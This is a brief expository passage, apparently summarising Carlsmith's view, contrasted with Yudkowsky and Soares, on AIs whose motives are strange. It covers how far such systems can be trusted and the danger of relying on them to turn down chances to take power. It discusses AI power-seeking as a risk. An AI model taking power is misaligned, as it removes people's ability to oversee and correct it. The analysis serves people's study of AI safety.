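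How much the gap matters depends on what an AI is used for. Carlsmith thinks an AI with strange motives can be reliable enough for ordinary use. If so, developers need good evidence about how it behaves, but they can leave its values partly unexplained. He is not as confident about AIs that are smarter than people. Relying on strange drives to make such an AI turn down chances to take power seems "extremely dangerous" to him, although he gives it better odds of working than Yudkowsky and Soares do.
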